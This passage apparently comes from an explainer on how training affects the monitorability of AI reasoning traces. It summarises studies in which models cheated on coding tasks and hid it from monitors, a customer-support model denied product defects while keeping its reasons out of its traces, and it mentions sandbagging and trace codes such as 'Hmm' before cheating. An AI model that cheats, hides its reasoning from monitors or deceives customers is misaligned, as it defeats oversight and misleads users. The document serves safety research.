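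Pressure can also come from parts of training unrelated to grading. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from writing text that its original version would have been unlikely to write. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its traces matched the cheating only in the run without the penalty. This may be because the original model would seldom have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text. Two runs are limited evidence, but they are a reason to check settings that seem harmless. Baker and colleagues list others, such as penalizing long traces and asking users to choose between responses after showing them summaries of the reasoning.

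### Rewarding traces for being informative

If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more informative. One approach is to reward the model when a monitor reads its trace and reaches the right verdict. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the model gets 4 points if the monitor correctly flags a behavior, 0 if the monitor correctly clears it, and −2 if the monitor is wrong either way. In the paper's test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), the monitor's task is to flag wrong answers. A model can therefore score higher by openly giving wrong answers than by giving right ones. The paper acknowledges that its reward does not guarantee the model will stay accurate.

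Bakker and Anwar avoid this by using neither a monitor nor labels of good and bad behavior. They reward a trace for mutual information, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the model's output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each question, the model writes several traces and outputs. The reward for one trace is

r = (1/L) × [ln p(own) − ln p(average)]

where L is the length of the output in tokens, p(own) is the probability of that output after its own trace, and p(average) is its average probability over all the traces for the question. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and ln(0.8/0.35) is 0.83, which the formula then divides by the output's length. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading its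 trace would not help anyone predict it.

Two additions are meant to keep the model from raising its reward in undesirable ways. First, the most informative quarter of the traces all get the same reward, so training concentrates on improving the others. Second, a penalty limits how much the model can change its output after a given trace. Without this penalty, a model could learn to begin its trace with "Hmm" whenever it was about to cheat and "Well" whenever it wasn't. Those words would be very informative about the output but useless to a reader who didn't know the code.

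The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces had lost information in different ways. They had trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered its monitorability on GPQA from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. This score combines the legibility and coverage ratings that Emmons and colleagues introduced. The new training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on another set of exam questions and 24% on AIME. Bakker and Anwar write in their abstract that the training recovered "most or all" of the lost monitorability across the three models, which overstates the 42% and 24% results.

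The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it from a monitor. The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer support agent. It had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and keep its reasons out of its traces.

| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Customer support, before | Customer support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated, or denied a defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
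| Share of those cases that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Cases that the monitor missed | 85.1% | 16.7% | 33.6% | 1.7% |

The last row is the rate of misbehavior multiplied by the share that the monitor missed. For customer support, the first and last rows cover only conversations about products with a defect. Both models improved considerably, partly because they misbehaved less. Most of the change in the coding model came from writing different traces, which led to correct code. Still, the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the cheating that remained.

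Longer traces do not explain these results. When the researchers simply rewarded length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the coding model's cheating, even though the traces were about as long as those from the new method. Removing copies of the final answer from the traces made little difference.

The method also helped with a model whose traces had not been deliberately degraded. On three tests with harmful requests, monitors that saw only part of a trace became better at predicting whether the response would be safe. For one monitor, balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75% on the first test and by about five points on each of the other two, even though the traces became shorter.

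The evidence that more traces contained consequential reasoning is weaker. For the model trained to write short traces, the share of traces with at least one consequential stretch of text rose from 37% to as much as 42%, but the confidence intervals overlap a lot. The traces influenced the output more and agreed with it more often on the coding and customer support tasks, but their influence did not increase on the tests with harmful requests.

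A trace can be informative about an output without revealing its cause. In the answer-key case for 16/64, the note in the prompt fixes the answer, so the output is almost equally likely after any trace, and the reward would be close to zero whether or not the trace mentioned the note. The method also doesn't test validity, since a trace that clearly leads to an answer is just as informative when the answer is wrong. It doesn't directly reward clear writing either. Bakker and Anwar say more work is needed to learn whether the gains survive further training or attempts to evade monitoring, especially as models get better at reasoning without a trace.

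### Keeping a score useful

The simplest safeguard is to keep a score out of training if people will later rely on it as evidence. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, gives the general rule that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior. If users need a clearer account of the reasoning, Baker and colleagues suggest having a separate model rewrite the trace, so that developers don't have to train the original to suit readers. Developers also need to check that they are following the rule. OpenAI found its mistakes only after building an automatic system to look for graders with access to traces.

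Rewarding a score is sometimes worth it, as with DeepSeek's language reward. The developer then can't use that score to tell whether the training worked, and needs a second measure that wasn't used in training and should fail in different ways. For a readability score, an expert's check of the steps is a better second measure than another LLM judge with similar instructions, which may give high scores to the same smooth but empty sentences. For monitoring, the second measure could be a set of tasks on which the developer can detect misbehavior without reading the trace. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, which other developers can use for this.

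A held-back measure loses value if developers keep using it to make choices. If they train 16 versions of a model and release the one that scores best on it, that score will probably exaggerate how good the version is. Fixing only the problems that a monitor finds has a similar effect, because the problems it misses remain. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that using a monitor to find bugs in their training tasks could have created a slight pressure of this kind.

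Developers should also measure the correlation again after each change to the model, its training data or the reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that outcome-based training improves monitorability with some training data but not with others, so a result from one training run may not apply to the next. To check a readability score, a developer could have experts who don't know the scores judge how valid the steps are in random samples of traces from before and after the change. About 185 traces per sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25. The samples should come from all the traces the model writes, because sampling only the best-scoring ones could hide the change.
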